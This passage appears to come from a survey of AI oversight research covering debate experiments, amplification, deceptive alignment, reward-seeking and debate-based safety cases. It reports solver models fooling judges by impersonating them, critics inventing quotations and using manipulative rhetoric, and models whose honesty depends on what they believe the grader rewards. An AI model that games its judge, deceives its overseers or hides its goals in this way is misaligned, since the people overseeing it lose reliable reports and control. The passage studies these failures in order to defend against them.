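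Results for model judges varied from model to model.

| Model judge | Right before debate | Right after debate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only the rise for GPT-5.2 and the fall for Gemma, a small open model, are statistically significant. Most of these models answered correctly before the debate began, so they had much less room to improve than the people did. To make the comparison fairer, Carro and colleagues also instructed models to hold the false general belief. Debate then raised the accuracy of Gemini 2.5 Pro from 3.5% to 20.2% but lowered that of Claude Sonnet 4 from 13.1% to 8.1%. The models may have stuck to the belief only because they were told to, so these results are weak evidence about judges that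 are genuinely mistaken.

### Persuasive style and misplaced trust

Debate should reward the better argument, but judges also respond to style. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, using four detective stories whose culprits they knew. In each debate, one side accused the culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect, and both could use only facts from the story. The researchers then rewrote one side's argument to make it longer, fill it with jargon, include logical fallacies, or exploit people's tendency to give too much weight to what they hear first.

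Each of 369 people judged one debate. On average, the rewriting moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2) towards the side that used it, whether or not that side was right. The study was too small to establish an effect for any single technique.

Liu and colleagues kept only rewritten debates that swayed at least one of six model judges and moved none in the opposite direction, so ordinary rhetoric may affect judges less than these results suggest. Training a debater to win could increase its effect.

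A judge who knows which answer the model prefers may also trust the model too much. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, asked 192 people difficult questions about law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. The participants knew that the model helping them was usually but not always right. Questioning it raised their accuracy from 55% to 71%, but they would have been more accurate if they had copied the model's first answers, which were right 75% of the time.

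Half of the participants first read the model's arguments for both possible answers, much like a one-turn debate. They were 73% accurate and the others 69%, a difference that could be due to chance, but the arguments made people more accurate on the questions the model had got wrong. In a second study, people researched a model's answers online and became more confident in them even when the answers were wrong. An oversight method therefore has to beat simply accepting the model's answer, which is a harder test than beating an unassisted person.

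Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) passed this test in *Human-AI Complementarity* by using people's votes only where the AI was unsure. The task was to check 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini models for factual errors. An AI rater was correct on 87.7% of them, and a majority vote of people was correct on 80.6%. But on the 280 sentences where the AI rater was least confident, it was correct on only 60.5%, compared with 71.3% for people. Using the people's votes for those sentences raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

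The researchers then gave people different kinds of help with these difficult sentences. Search results and quoted evidence raised the accuracy of individual raters from 69.3% to 73.3%. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict helped when the verdict was right, but made people less accurate than unassisted raters when it was wrong. Showing two AI arguments, one for each verdict, neither helped when the AI was right nor hurt when it was wrong, and people may have ignored the arguments.

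Human raters who saw the evidence judged 84.5% of the difficult sentences correctly by majority vote. They got about 67 more sentences right than the AI rater did, or 3.5% of the full set, which accounts for the rise in overall accuracy to 91.3%. But once the human raters had more practice, the evidence no longer helped them, and seeing the AI's verdict and confidence made them less accurate.

### What a weak judge needs from a critic

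Elasky and colleagues offer an explanation for the mixed results with model judges. In their experiments, a model proposed a solution to a programming problem or an abstract puzzle. A second copy, the critic, agreed or disagreed and gave reasons. A weaker model, which could see the whole problem, then judged the solution. Neither copy had to defend an answer it would have rejected.

The judges' scores are macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong answers. If 61% of answers are right, a judge who approves everything has an accuracy of 61% but a macro-F1 of 38%. The last two columns of the table show how often judges who reached the right verdict had worked through the solution themselves.

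| Debater and judge | Task | Gain over consultancy, in points | Judge checked, without critic | Judge checked, with critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.5 | Puzzles | 15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3 Flash | Puzzles | 14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Qwen3.5-122B and 35B | Programming | 14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B and 20B | Programming | 1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

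Debate helped in the first three pairings, where the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions and the judge tested the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge at this, and the judge often summarised the critique without checking it. With only five pairings, Elasky and colleagues can't tell whether these conditions or differences in general ability explain the results. The gain for the larger Qwen pairing also fell to 7.3 points when they simplified the judge's instructions.

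A commenter on the work objected that macro-F1 might overstate debate's benefit, since consultancy makes judges approve more answers. The researchers recalculated the results as plain accuracy and still found gains of 7.6 to 10.9 points in the three successful pairings. The commenter also doubted that this was really debate, because a critic who is free to agree is closer to an assistant than an opponent. That objection has some force, because in the successful pairings the judge ended up about as accurate as the critic, and further rounds of argument changed almost nothing. The experiment therefore supports asking a better-informed model for a second opinion, but provides little evidence about what happens when that model is rewarded for winning.

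### Training a solver and a critic together

Early attempts to train debaters did not make judges significantly more accurate. In 2024, *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* reported the first significant gain, about four percentage points, with debaters who had to defend assigned answers. In August 2026, Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a larger test of whether the trained model M itself gives better answers.

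M, a model of the same class as Gemini 2.5 Flash, solved a competition mathematics problem as Alice and criticised that solution as Bob. It could reason privately in either role before writing its visible response. The judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a smaller model that did not change during training. It read the problem, the solution and the critique, and decided whether Alice's final answer was right.

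The judge voted eight times on each solution. Alice's reward r was the share of votes in her favour, and Bob's was 1 − r. Each training batch contained examples of both roles, so the same network learned to solve and to criticise.

On its own, the judge solved 66.7% of the test problems. M started slightly below that but soon overtook the judge, so a weaker model supervised a stronger one for most of the training. The researchers compared debate with training on the judge's verdicts without Bob, and with training on the true answers. They otherwise used the true answers only to measure accuracy.

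| Source of Alice's reward | Peak accuracy on test problems |
|---|---|
| Judge, without a critic | 72.6% |
| Judge, with a critic | 74.7% |
| True answers | 77.3% |

Debate recovered 45% of the gap between training on the judge alone and training on the true answers:

(74.7 − 72.6) / (77.3 − 72.6) = 2.1 / 4.7 ≈ 45%

Small changes in the results would shift this percentage a lot because the gap is narrow. Kenton and colleagues did only one training run on the true answers. If that run had peaked one point higher, debate would have recovered about 37% of the gap, and if it had peaked one point lower, about 57%. They pooled four debate runs and three runs without a critic. They note that their statistics overstate the certainty of the result because they treat several attempts at the same problem as independent.

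After the peak, Alice's accuracy fell without Bob as she learned to fool the judge, but with Bob it stayed close to its peak through many more training steps. This difference matters more than the peak itself because developers without an answer key can't see when accuracy peaks, so they need a method that doesn't depend on stopping at the right moment.

### How the solver fooled the judge

To measure reward hacking, Kenton and colleagues tracked how closely the judge's verdicts matched the truth, using the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC). It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth. If the judge accepts a right answers and c wrong ones, and rejects b wrong answers and d right ones, then

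MCC = (a × b − c × d) / √((a + c)(a + d)(b + c)(b + d))

In this invented example, Alice answers 100 problems, 75 of them correctly, at two points in training.

| | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 70 of 75 | 74 of 75 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 10 of 25 | 22 of 25 |
| Alice's average reward | 0.80 | 0.96 |
| Judge's accuracy | 85% | 77% |
| MCC | 0.58 | 0.24 |

Alice solves no more problems than before, but her reward has risen because the judge now accepts nearly all her mistakes. In the real experiment, MCC declined steadily without Bob and stayed stable for much longer with him.

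Alice's most common trick was to insert comments written as if by the judge or Bob. She did this in about 90% of her solutions by the time training was 30% complete, and in almost all of them by 60%. She also used authoritative language and declared problems flawed. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. When Alice trained against Bob, she did not impersonate either of them late in training, although she still took shortcuts and occasionally declared a problem flawed.

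Tricks like these may spread quickly because they work on almost any problem, whereas a mathematical technique works on only some. Kenton and colleagues suggest this to explain why training on only a fifth of the data hurt M's performance on new problems more when it trained on true answers than when it trained on the judge's verdicts. The result suggests that learning to convince the judge generalises more easily than learning mathematics.

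Simpler defences did not work. When the judge compared two solutions instead of assessing one, Alice learned to fool it even faster. When Alice had to write short numbered steps for the judge to check, the peak was lower and the decline steeper.

Debate also improved accuracy when the researchers told Alice to give wrong answers. Her accuracy was low at first, but training raised it to about the usual peak, presumably because solving the problem was an easier way to win than defending a wrong answer. Training without a critic also overcame the instruction, before Alice began to fool the judge. A model that had learned to deceive on its own, rather than on instruction, might be harder to correct.

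### The critic fools the judge too

Bob sometimes won by pointing out real gaps in Alice's reasoning. At other times he objected to trivial ambiguities in the problem, such as whether a number could be complex. His default instructions told him to confirm correct solutions, but he received more reward when Alice lost, and by late training he rarely conceded.

Kenton and colleagues compare Bob to a defence attorney who argues as strongly as possible whether or not the client is guilty. They are willing to let Bob lie because developers would discard his critiques after training and use only Alice's first answer. But they found that he also wrote in bold and capital letters and demanded that the judge reject Alice's "catastrophic" errors.

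When Bob's critiques had no length limit, he wrote more and more and soon won on almost every problem, and Alice's accuracy collapsed. One would expect this from the reward, because if Bob always wins, Alice receives 0 for right and wrong answers alike, and M can't learn from the verdicts which are right. Limits of 50, 100 and 150 words all prevented the collapse. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably teach debaters to fool the judge unless such restrictions prevent it.

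The 150-word limit may be too short for a critic to explain a subtle mistake. There are also obstacles besides Bob's own ability. In a separate experiment, the researchers used the true answers to reward Bob for assessing solutions correctly, and he learned to do it reasonably well. When they instead rewarded him for convincing the judge of the correct verdict, he improved only slowly. The judge's verdicts may have been too inconsistent to give a clear signal, or too hard to change.

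A rebuttal from Alice can help when the judge is even weaker. Kenton and colleagues prevented the judge from reasoning before its verdict and limited it to fewer than 50 words. With this judge, training worked better with a critique than without one, and better still when Alice could also rebut it. Accuracy then nearly matched what the normal judge had achieved with a critique alone. The normal judge gained nothing from a rebuttal. In the debates with the weaker judge, Bob invented quotations from Alice's solution, and Alice replied with capital letters and accusations.

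### Why similar experiments disagree

Wells and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment at about the same time, but found that reward hacking became worse. They also trained a solver and a critic on mathematics problems. With a weak judge, debate led to more accurate solutions than training without a critic. But the critic learned to attack every solution in harsh, emotional language, and the judge rejected more and more correct ones. In the longer version of the debate, the critic learned to agree with the solver at first, then attack the solution in its final statement, when the solver could no longer reply.

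The solver could still improve, because correct answers only had to receive more reward on average than wrong ones. If a judge accepts 20% of right answers and 5% of wrong ones, it rejects most right answers, but a right answer still receives four times as much reward on average. A critic that made the judge reject everything would remove that difference.

Much of the disagreement probably arose because Kenton and colleagues limited the length of critiques, to stop the critic from dominating, and used harder problems. According to their paper, the starting model of Wells and colleagues had nearly mastered its problems, so the team restricted its reasoning to 768 tokens to leave room for improvement. The results Wells and colleagues presented came from a single random seed, so chance may also have played a part.

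Arcadia Alignment, a research group, tested whether the critic needs training at all. Instead of training a model, they generated 50 solutions to each question, 50 critiques of every solution and 20 rebuttals of every critique, which took more than 50,000 calls to a model per question. They then imitated training by drawing n solutions from the pool and keeping the one the judge rated highest. In a pool of N solutions, the one ranked r-th from the bottom survives with probability

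(r/N)ⁿ − ((r − 1)/N)ⁿ

With ten random draws from 50 solutions, the judge's favourite is selected 18% of the time, compared with 2% for a single draw. The same method selects the critiques that count most against a solution.

On programming questions, selecting solutions without a critic raised the judge's approval but lowered accuracy. Adding a critic reversed the decline. Selecting the most effective critiques made no further measurable difference, so an untrained critic seemed to provide nearly all the benefit. But the main test used only 28 questions across three subjects, and the researchers could not rule out a small effect from selecting critiques.

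This appears to conflict with the DeepMind result. In preliminary tests, critics that did not learn alongside Alice did no better than no critic, and Kenton and colleagues concluded that both roles must be trained. But Arcadia Alignment selected from a fixed pool of solutions to each question, so its solver couldn't develop a trick that worked on every question, as Alice did when she posed as the judge. A fixed critic may be enough when the solver has little opportunity to adapt, but may become inadequate if training continues for long enough.

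The findings on rebuttals are more consistent. Elasky and colleagues saw no benefit with judges that could reason at length, and neither did Kenton and colleagues with their normal judge. Arcadia Alignment used a weak judge that, much like DeepMind's weakened judge, gave its verdict in a single token without reasoning first. Rebuttals helped it on programming questions and abstract puzzles but hurt it on formal mathematical proofs.

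### What the combined procedure would change

Hubinger's combined procedure has people write the arguments with M's advice, which none of these training experiments did. A person might refuse to pass on invented quotations or a message made to look like it came from the judge. But people who want to win might learn to use the long, jargon-filled arguments that swayed the judges in the detective debates. The experiments with AI assistance also suggest people would sometimes trust M's advice when they shouldn't.

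The DeepMind experiment also had no imitation loss. Alice's main trick was pretending to be the judge. An amplified human would hardly ever do that, so training M to imitate that human's answers might discourage it. If people wrote measured critiques for Bob to imitate, the loss might also restrain him without a word limit. No experiment has tested either possibility.

Even as tests of debate alone, these experiments are much simpler than the protocols with theoretical guarantees. Bob makes one short attack on a finished solution, and the debate never narrows to a subclaim that the judge can check. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou built the first complete version of prover-estimator debate with reinforcement learning and language models. They report misaligned incentives even though they carefully matched the rewards to the theory's assumptions.

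All the training results described here come from tasks with answers that researchers can check. In mathematics, for example, a judge can sometimes work out the one correct final answer without trusting either debater. A transit plan has no such answer, and a judge may find it much harder to tell a persuasive mistake about its effects from a sound prediction. For tasks like this, Kenton and colleagues suggest training with small models and measuring the results with a more powerful one. This could reveal tricks that work only on the weaker judge, but not mistakes that both judges make.

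## Does each round of imitation preserve trustworthiness?

M helps to produce the answers that train the next M, so trusting M after many rounds requires an argument that covers all of them. The usual argument is an induction:

1. The first M is trustworthy.
2. If M is trustworthy, so is a human who answers with M's help.
3. If that assisted human is trustworthy, so is the next M, which learns to imitate them.

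Steps 2 and 3 have to hold in every round, including late rounds when M knows far more than H.

The meaning of "trustworthy" is also unclear here. A 2018 essay, *Problems with Amplification/Distillation*, argues that an AI system is aligned only for certain tasks and with certain powers. A spam filter may be safe if it can only sort messages, but not if it can also influence who sends them. Each round gives M harder tasks and more options, so it isn't enough for the new M to behave well on the tasks the old one did.

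A reader replied in the comments that Christiano wants to preserve corrigibility in each M rather than a fixed set of values. A corrigible M tries to help its user and keep the user in control. Slightly wrong values might give an M a reason to resist correction, but a mistake about corrigibility would probably have to be bigger to cause the same problem. The reader warned that this advantage might be an illusion.

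### How errors multiply

Even an aligned M makes mistakes, and amplification combines many of its answers. Suppose each question splits into four subquestions, three levels deep, so copies of M answer 4³ = 64 questions at the bottom of the tree. If each answer has a 98% chance of being right and any mistake makes the top answer wrong, the top answer is right only 0.98⁶⁴ ≈ 27% of the time, even if every H combines the answers perfectly.

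H could instead put each of those 64 questions to three copies of M and take the majority answer. This raises the figure to about 93% if the copies make mistakes independently. But they are copies of one network, so they will often make the same mistakes.

| Answers at the bottom | Chance that each is right | Chance that the top answer is right |
|---|---|---|
| One copy of M | 98% | 27% |
| Majority of three, no shared mistakes | 99.9% | 93% |
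| Majority of three, half of mistakes shared | 99.0% | 52% |
| Majority of three, all mistakes shared | 98% | 27% |

When half the mistakes are shared, every copy gets the same 1% of questions wrong. Adding voters can't correct those mistakes, so even with a thousand copies per question, the top answer would be right at most 0.99⁶⁴ ≈ 53% of the time.

If mistakes were independent, voting at every level of the tree would make the top answer wrong only about once in a million times, though it would take 12³ = 1,728 answers at the bottom. If every H asked the same subquestions, shared mistakes would again limit accuracy to 53%.

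Distillation can remove some errors too. An independent researcher adapted the 2018 code so that the program playing H sometimes failed. In a small test on easy problems, M became more reliable than the faulty overseer that trained it. One would expect this if the failures were random, but the evidence is weak. The researcher considered most of the other results uninformative and left the field in 2020 before running larger experiments or replacing imitation with reinforcement learning.

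### Trustworthy parts in an untrustworthy whole

Step 2 could fail even if nobody in the tree made a mistake. Yudkowsky objects that aligned parts need not make an aligned whole. He starts from the philosopher John Searle's Chinese room, in which a person who speaks only English follows written rules for manipulating Chinese symbols and produces fluent Chinese replies without understanding them. Yudkowsky points out that if someone asks the room to order dinner, the person inside can't express their own taste in food.

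Yudkowsky's example is a group of agents who each live for one day. They begin the day knowing arithmetic and can understand algebra by the end of it. He asks how such agents could invent Hessian-free optimisation, a method for training neural networks that relies on calculus and has no simple everyday analogy. He expects they would either fail or run a larger algorithm that none of them understands. In the second case, their good intentions would not influence what the algorithm does.

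Christiano accepts that this can happen, but hopes to combine agents without adding harmful optimisation. He thinks the disagreement is about how far people can divide intellectual work, and proposed settling it with experiments on simple tasks. The experiments on splitting questions do not settle it, because they measured whether the combined answers were right, not what a large tree would optimise for.

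A single bad input, such as a corrupting message that people pass on, can also make a tree go wrong. In the tree with 64 questions at the bottom, the message needs only three steps to reach the top. Voting protects less against this than against ordinary mistakes, because a message that persuades one copy of H will probably persuade the others. If the message affects the final answer, M trains on that answer and might produce something similar in the next round, without anyone putting the message into the tree again.

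*Problems with Amplification/Distillation* describes how manipulation could arise even without a bad input. If H asks several copies of M for a plan and stops as soon as one offers a plan H likes, distillation trains M to produce plans that win H over quickly. After a few rounds, M could be very good at manipulating H, who by then relies on M to notice such problems. Having H look for corrupted copies may not help, because this favours copies that look uncorrupted. A well-meaning H who distrusted the people in later rounds might even use M to manipulate them.

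The essay concedes that trainers could easily fix these particular problems, for example by having H read every plan before choosing. But fixing problems one at a time gives little assurance that none remain, and the essay calls for a principled reason to expect such problems to be rare.

### What a good imitation might leave out

Step 3 depends on what M learns from the amplified human's answers. To show why this is hard to check, Yudkowsky uses the example of a program that solves Rubik's Cubes. It is easy to test that the program solves them, but much harder to test that it does nothing else, such as using the computer's memory to send mobile phone signals.

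A perfect imitation of a person would have no hidden extras of this kind, which attracted Yudkowsky to Christiano's approach. Real imitations are imperfect, though, and the type of imperfection matters. Yudkowsky thinks a copy of Christiano that was only slightly less intelligent would be fairly safe, but a copy that people merely can't tell from the original could still have any flaw that people can't detect.

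Exact imitation may also require a very capable model. A person is much smarter than a pocket calculator but can't imitate one without pencil and paper, because imitation requires all of the calculator's abilities on top of the person's own. Christiano doesn't expect perfect imitation. He wants imperfect copies that "mess up all over the place" but never optimise for anything harmful, and he relies on a smarter overseer with insight into M's reasoning to confirm that they don't.

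The hardest case for an overseer is deceptive alignment, in which M has its own goal but imitates H well during training so that training won't change that goal. Its answers would look right until it detected an opportunity to act differently. Hubinger's survey of 11 proposals describes two checks that examine more than M's answers.

In intermittent oversight, Amp(M) inspects the model in training each time the trainers update the copy that produces its training answers. Amp(M) uses transparency tools and searches for inputs that make the model misbehave. Amp(M) is at least as strong as the copies the model has learned to imitate, but the model may still be stronger than Amp(M) if it has found a more efficient way to do what those copies do. The model could also become deceptive between inspections and learn to hide this before the next one.

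Relaxed adversarial training makes the inspection part of the training objective:

L(M) = D + μ × P

Here D is the imitation loss, P is Amp(M)'s estimate of the probability of catastrophic behaviour, and μ sets the weight of that estimate. The catastrophe penalty in Hubinger's combined procedure serves the same purpose. Ordinary adversarial training needs an actual input on which M fails, but trainers may be unable to construct the right one, such as convincing evidence that training is over. The relaxed version needs only an estimate of the risk.

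This check can push M away from deception from the start, before M has anything to hide. But M may learn to pass the check without becoming safe, just as a coding model can learn to pass tests without solving the problem. Hubinger thinks approval-based amplification could make this worse, since it already rewards M for fooling H.

Both checks depend on tools that can reveal why a network gives its answers. Because deception may be hard to detect directly, Hubinger suggests checking for a simpler property, myopia. A myopic model chooses its output by a fixed standard, such as closeness to what HCH would answer, without considering the output's later effects. Such a model has no incentive to behave well now to gain an opportunity later. It also has no incentive to acquire more computers to imitate people better, as a model that optimized for the accuracy of all its future imitations might.

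This gives the tools a clearer target, but the model may still be optimizing against them. Hubinger says that the balance between the two sides will probably depend heavily on which transparency tools the overseer has. In a later discussion with Yudkowsky, he agreed that it is not safe to amplify a model whose only guarantee is that it appears to behave like a trusted person.

### The case that imitation is safe

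Cohen and Hutter think such fears are misplaced for systems that only imitate people. They observe that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and that very few would accept human extinction if they did. A model that took control and let humanity die out would therefore imitate people very badly, and training pushes M to imitate them well.

They give two replies to the argument about deceptive alignment. The first is that a planner hidden inside M would have no reason to believe that the world continues after the current training step. It exists only because it helps predict what a person will do, and its actions have never visibly affected anything outside one short computation. So it wouldn't think of waiting for a later opportunity.

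The second is that the planner could not protect itself from training. M must contain some part that predicts the human's answer, and during training a deceptive planner only approves that prediction. Cohen and Hutter compare this to a job a rock could do. Training would tend to remove the planner or turn it into something that improves the predictions.

The second reply is persuasive if M's only objective is to predict human answers and training reliably removes parts that contribute nothing. The first is harder to accept if M is a language model, because it may have read a great deal about how developers train and use such models. Cohen and Hutter note that the original examples of deceptive alignment involve reinforcement learning, not imitation. Their defence is therefore weaker for the combined procedure, which also rewards M for helping its side win.

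### What the debate reward adds

A reward could change what M is trying to do, even if M never cheats. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, distinguishes reward hacking from reward-seeking, which means reasoning about what will earn a high reward and then acting on that reasoning. A program that steers a boat in circles to collect points in a racing game is hacking its reward, but it isn't seeking reward because it has no concept of it. If a coding model decides not to cheat only because a grader would probably notice, it is seeking reward without hacking it.

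The second model is hard to recognise because it behaves exactly as its developers want while it is being graded. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), from OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, tested for this kind of model in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* by changing what models believe about their grader. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training, and trained two copies of each version on invented documents. One copy learned that the grader rewards completing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other learned the reverse.

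Each copy then faced a coding task that it could complete only by breaking a promise to be honest.

| Stage of training | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards completion | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version usually kept its promise if it believed that the grader wanted honesty, so its good behaviour depended heavily on that belief. Reading so much about honesty seems to have made the early version more honest whichever documents it received, so the difference between the copies is more informative than either figure alone. On 14 coding tests, later versions also tended to side more with the grader against users and developers, although the strength of the trend varied.

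The effect may not appear in every model. In a course project, *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) failed to replicate it in Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning.

Researchers don't yet know why some training runs produce reward-seeking and others don't. Højmark and colleagues expect more of it as training grows, because working out what the grader rewards helps in many tasks. *Physics of RL* explores this idea with a simple mathematical model, in which more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge, even if it is very rare at the start. In December 2026, Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* introduced trait selection decomposition, a framework for measuring the pressures that make a trait more common during reinforcement learning. Trainers could use such measurements to identify which part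 of the combined procedure is responsible if M starts to seek reward.

The combined procedure seems likely to create such pressure. Knowing what the judge likes helps M in every debate, while knowing how long it takes to get a passport helps only in a few debates about travel. Fading out the debate reward might not undo the effect, because a model that had learned to work out what its trainers reward could also do well at imitation by working out what the amplified human would write. It would score very well in both phases, and step 3 of the induction would fail without any visible sign.

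Trainers could look for this by running the test with opposite beliefs after each round, using documents about what the judge prefers. The test needs no transparency tools, but it measures only whether M follows the judge's supposed preferences in the situations tested, so it couldn't rule out every other hidden goal.

### Do traits grow when models train on their own answers?

If M did pick up a bad trait, repeated rounds might strengthen it. Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) looked for this effect in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*. "Idempotent" means that repeating an operation changes nothing further. They gave open models one of seven traits, such as sycophancy, superstitious optimism or contempt for humanity, then trained each new model on the previous model's output. Another model scored the strength of the trait from 1 to 100. They counted a trait as amplified if its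 score was at least 15 points above the starting level in the fourth round or later.

With plain imitation, where each round restarted from the original model, traits mostly stayed the same or faded. When the models trained on documents, only 12 of 270 runs amplified a trait. When they trained on chat answers, tiny changes could reverse the result. Superstitious optimism grew when the first model had learned from 24 examples but almost vanished with 26. Most of the models whose traits grew also became less coherent, and some ended up writing little except emojis.

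The exception was preference training, in which a model learns to favour one answer over another. Each round started from the previous round's model and trained it to prefer that model's answers to the original model's. Traits often grew steadily stronger, while the answers remained fairly coherent. When every round started from the original model instead, this growth mostly disappeared.

For amplification, this suggests distilling each new M from the same original model, as long as M can relearn everything it needs from the latest answers. The 2018 experiment instead trained one M continuously. The combined procedure would probably also train M continuously, and it rewards some debate arguments over others, which makes it more like the exception.

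The induction also requires that good traits don't fade. The results are encouraging on this point, since traits lasted for at least 20 rounds when the first model had learned them from enough examples and each later model had enough examples to copy. However, Roe and colleagues used small datasets and single questions, and their models did not assist a human. In amplification, M also becomes more capable each round, which could change how a trait affects its behaviour.

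### What a safety case would have to assume

A developer could avoid relying on a long induction by continuing to check and retrain M while people use it. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, work out what this would involve. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use. The four researchers, all at the UK government's AI Security Institute, consider an AI agent that does AI research inside a company and might sabotage it, for example by producing false results. The developer would have to defend four claims:

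1. Training has taught the agent to play the debate game nearly as well as possible.
2. An agent that plays this well gives wrong answers only rarely.
3. Its error rate stays low while the company uses it.
4. The company can tolerate that many errors without an unacceptable outcome.

The first claim requires what Buhl and colleagues call exploration guarantees. A model might deliberately avoid a strong argument so that training never reinforces it, and training would then appear to have converged when it hadn't. One suggested test is to keep Alice fixed and continue training Bob against her. If her reward hardly falls, she probably wasn't holding back. Buhl and colleagues don't know how to get a robust guarantee and call this a major gap.

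For the second claim to hold, the debate protocol must prevent obfuscated arguments, and most of the arguments it handles must be stable enough to survive small errors. The human judgements must also be good. Random mistakes should average out during training, but biases won't. Buhl and colleagues expect getting good judgements to be among the hardest parts, even though they limit the agent to research questions without value judgements, which excludes questions such as comparing two transit designs.

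The third claim depends on constant retraining. Debates evaluate every answer and action, and the agent regularly trains on the results. This works only when the stakes are low, meaning that

damage from one bad decision × number of decisions before retraining

is small compared with what is at stake. If a bad decision can cost at most $1,000 and the agent makes 500 decisions between updates, the damage in that time is at most $500,000. For a decision that could cause a catastrophe by itself, retraining would come too late.

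To keep the stakes low, the agent works in a data centre with no outside connection. It might run for 12 hours and send back a research paper, after which the company resets the data centre. A version of the model then debates the paper several times, and the company uses the paper only if it passes every debate. If each debate had an independent 50% chance of catching a false paper, ten debates would let through about one false paper in a thousand. But if a sound paper had a 95% chance of passing each debate, only about 60% of sound papers would pass all ten.

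For the fourth claim, Buhl and colleagues treat the remaining errors as if the agent had chosen them to do as much damage as possible. They do not think anyone can yet make a strong safety argument of this kind, but they hope better techniques will make it possible.

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises alignment safety cases in general because developers would mostly use them to justify a finished system. In industries where failures can kill people, engineers use safety cases throughout a system's life to find and reduce hazards. The debate sketch partly meets this criticism by specifying the training, the isolated data centre and the retraining together, before anyone has built the agent.
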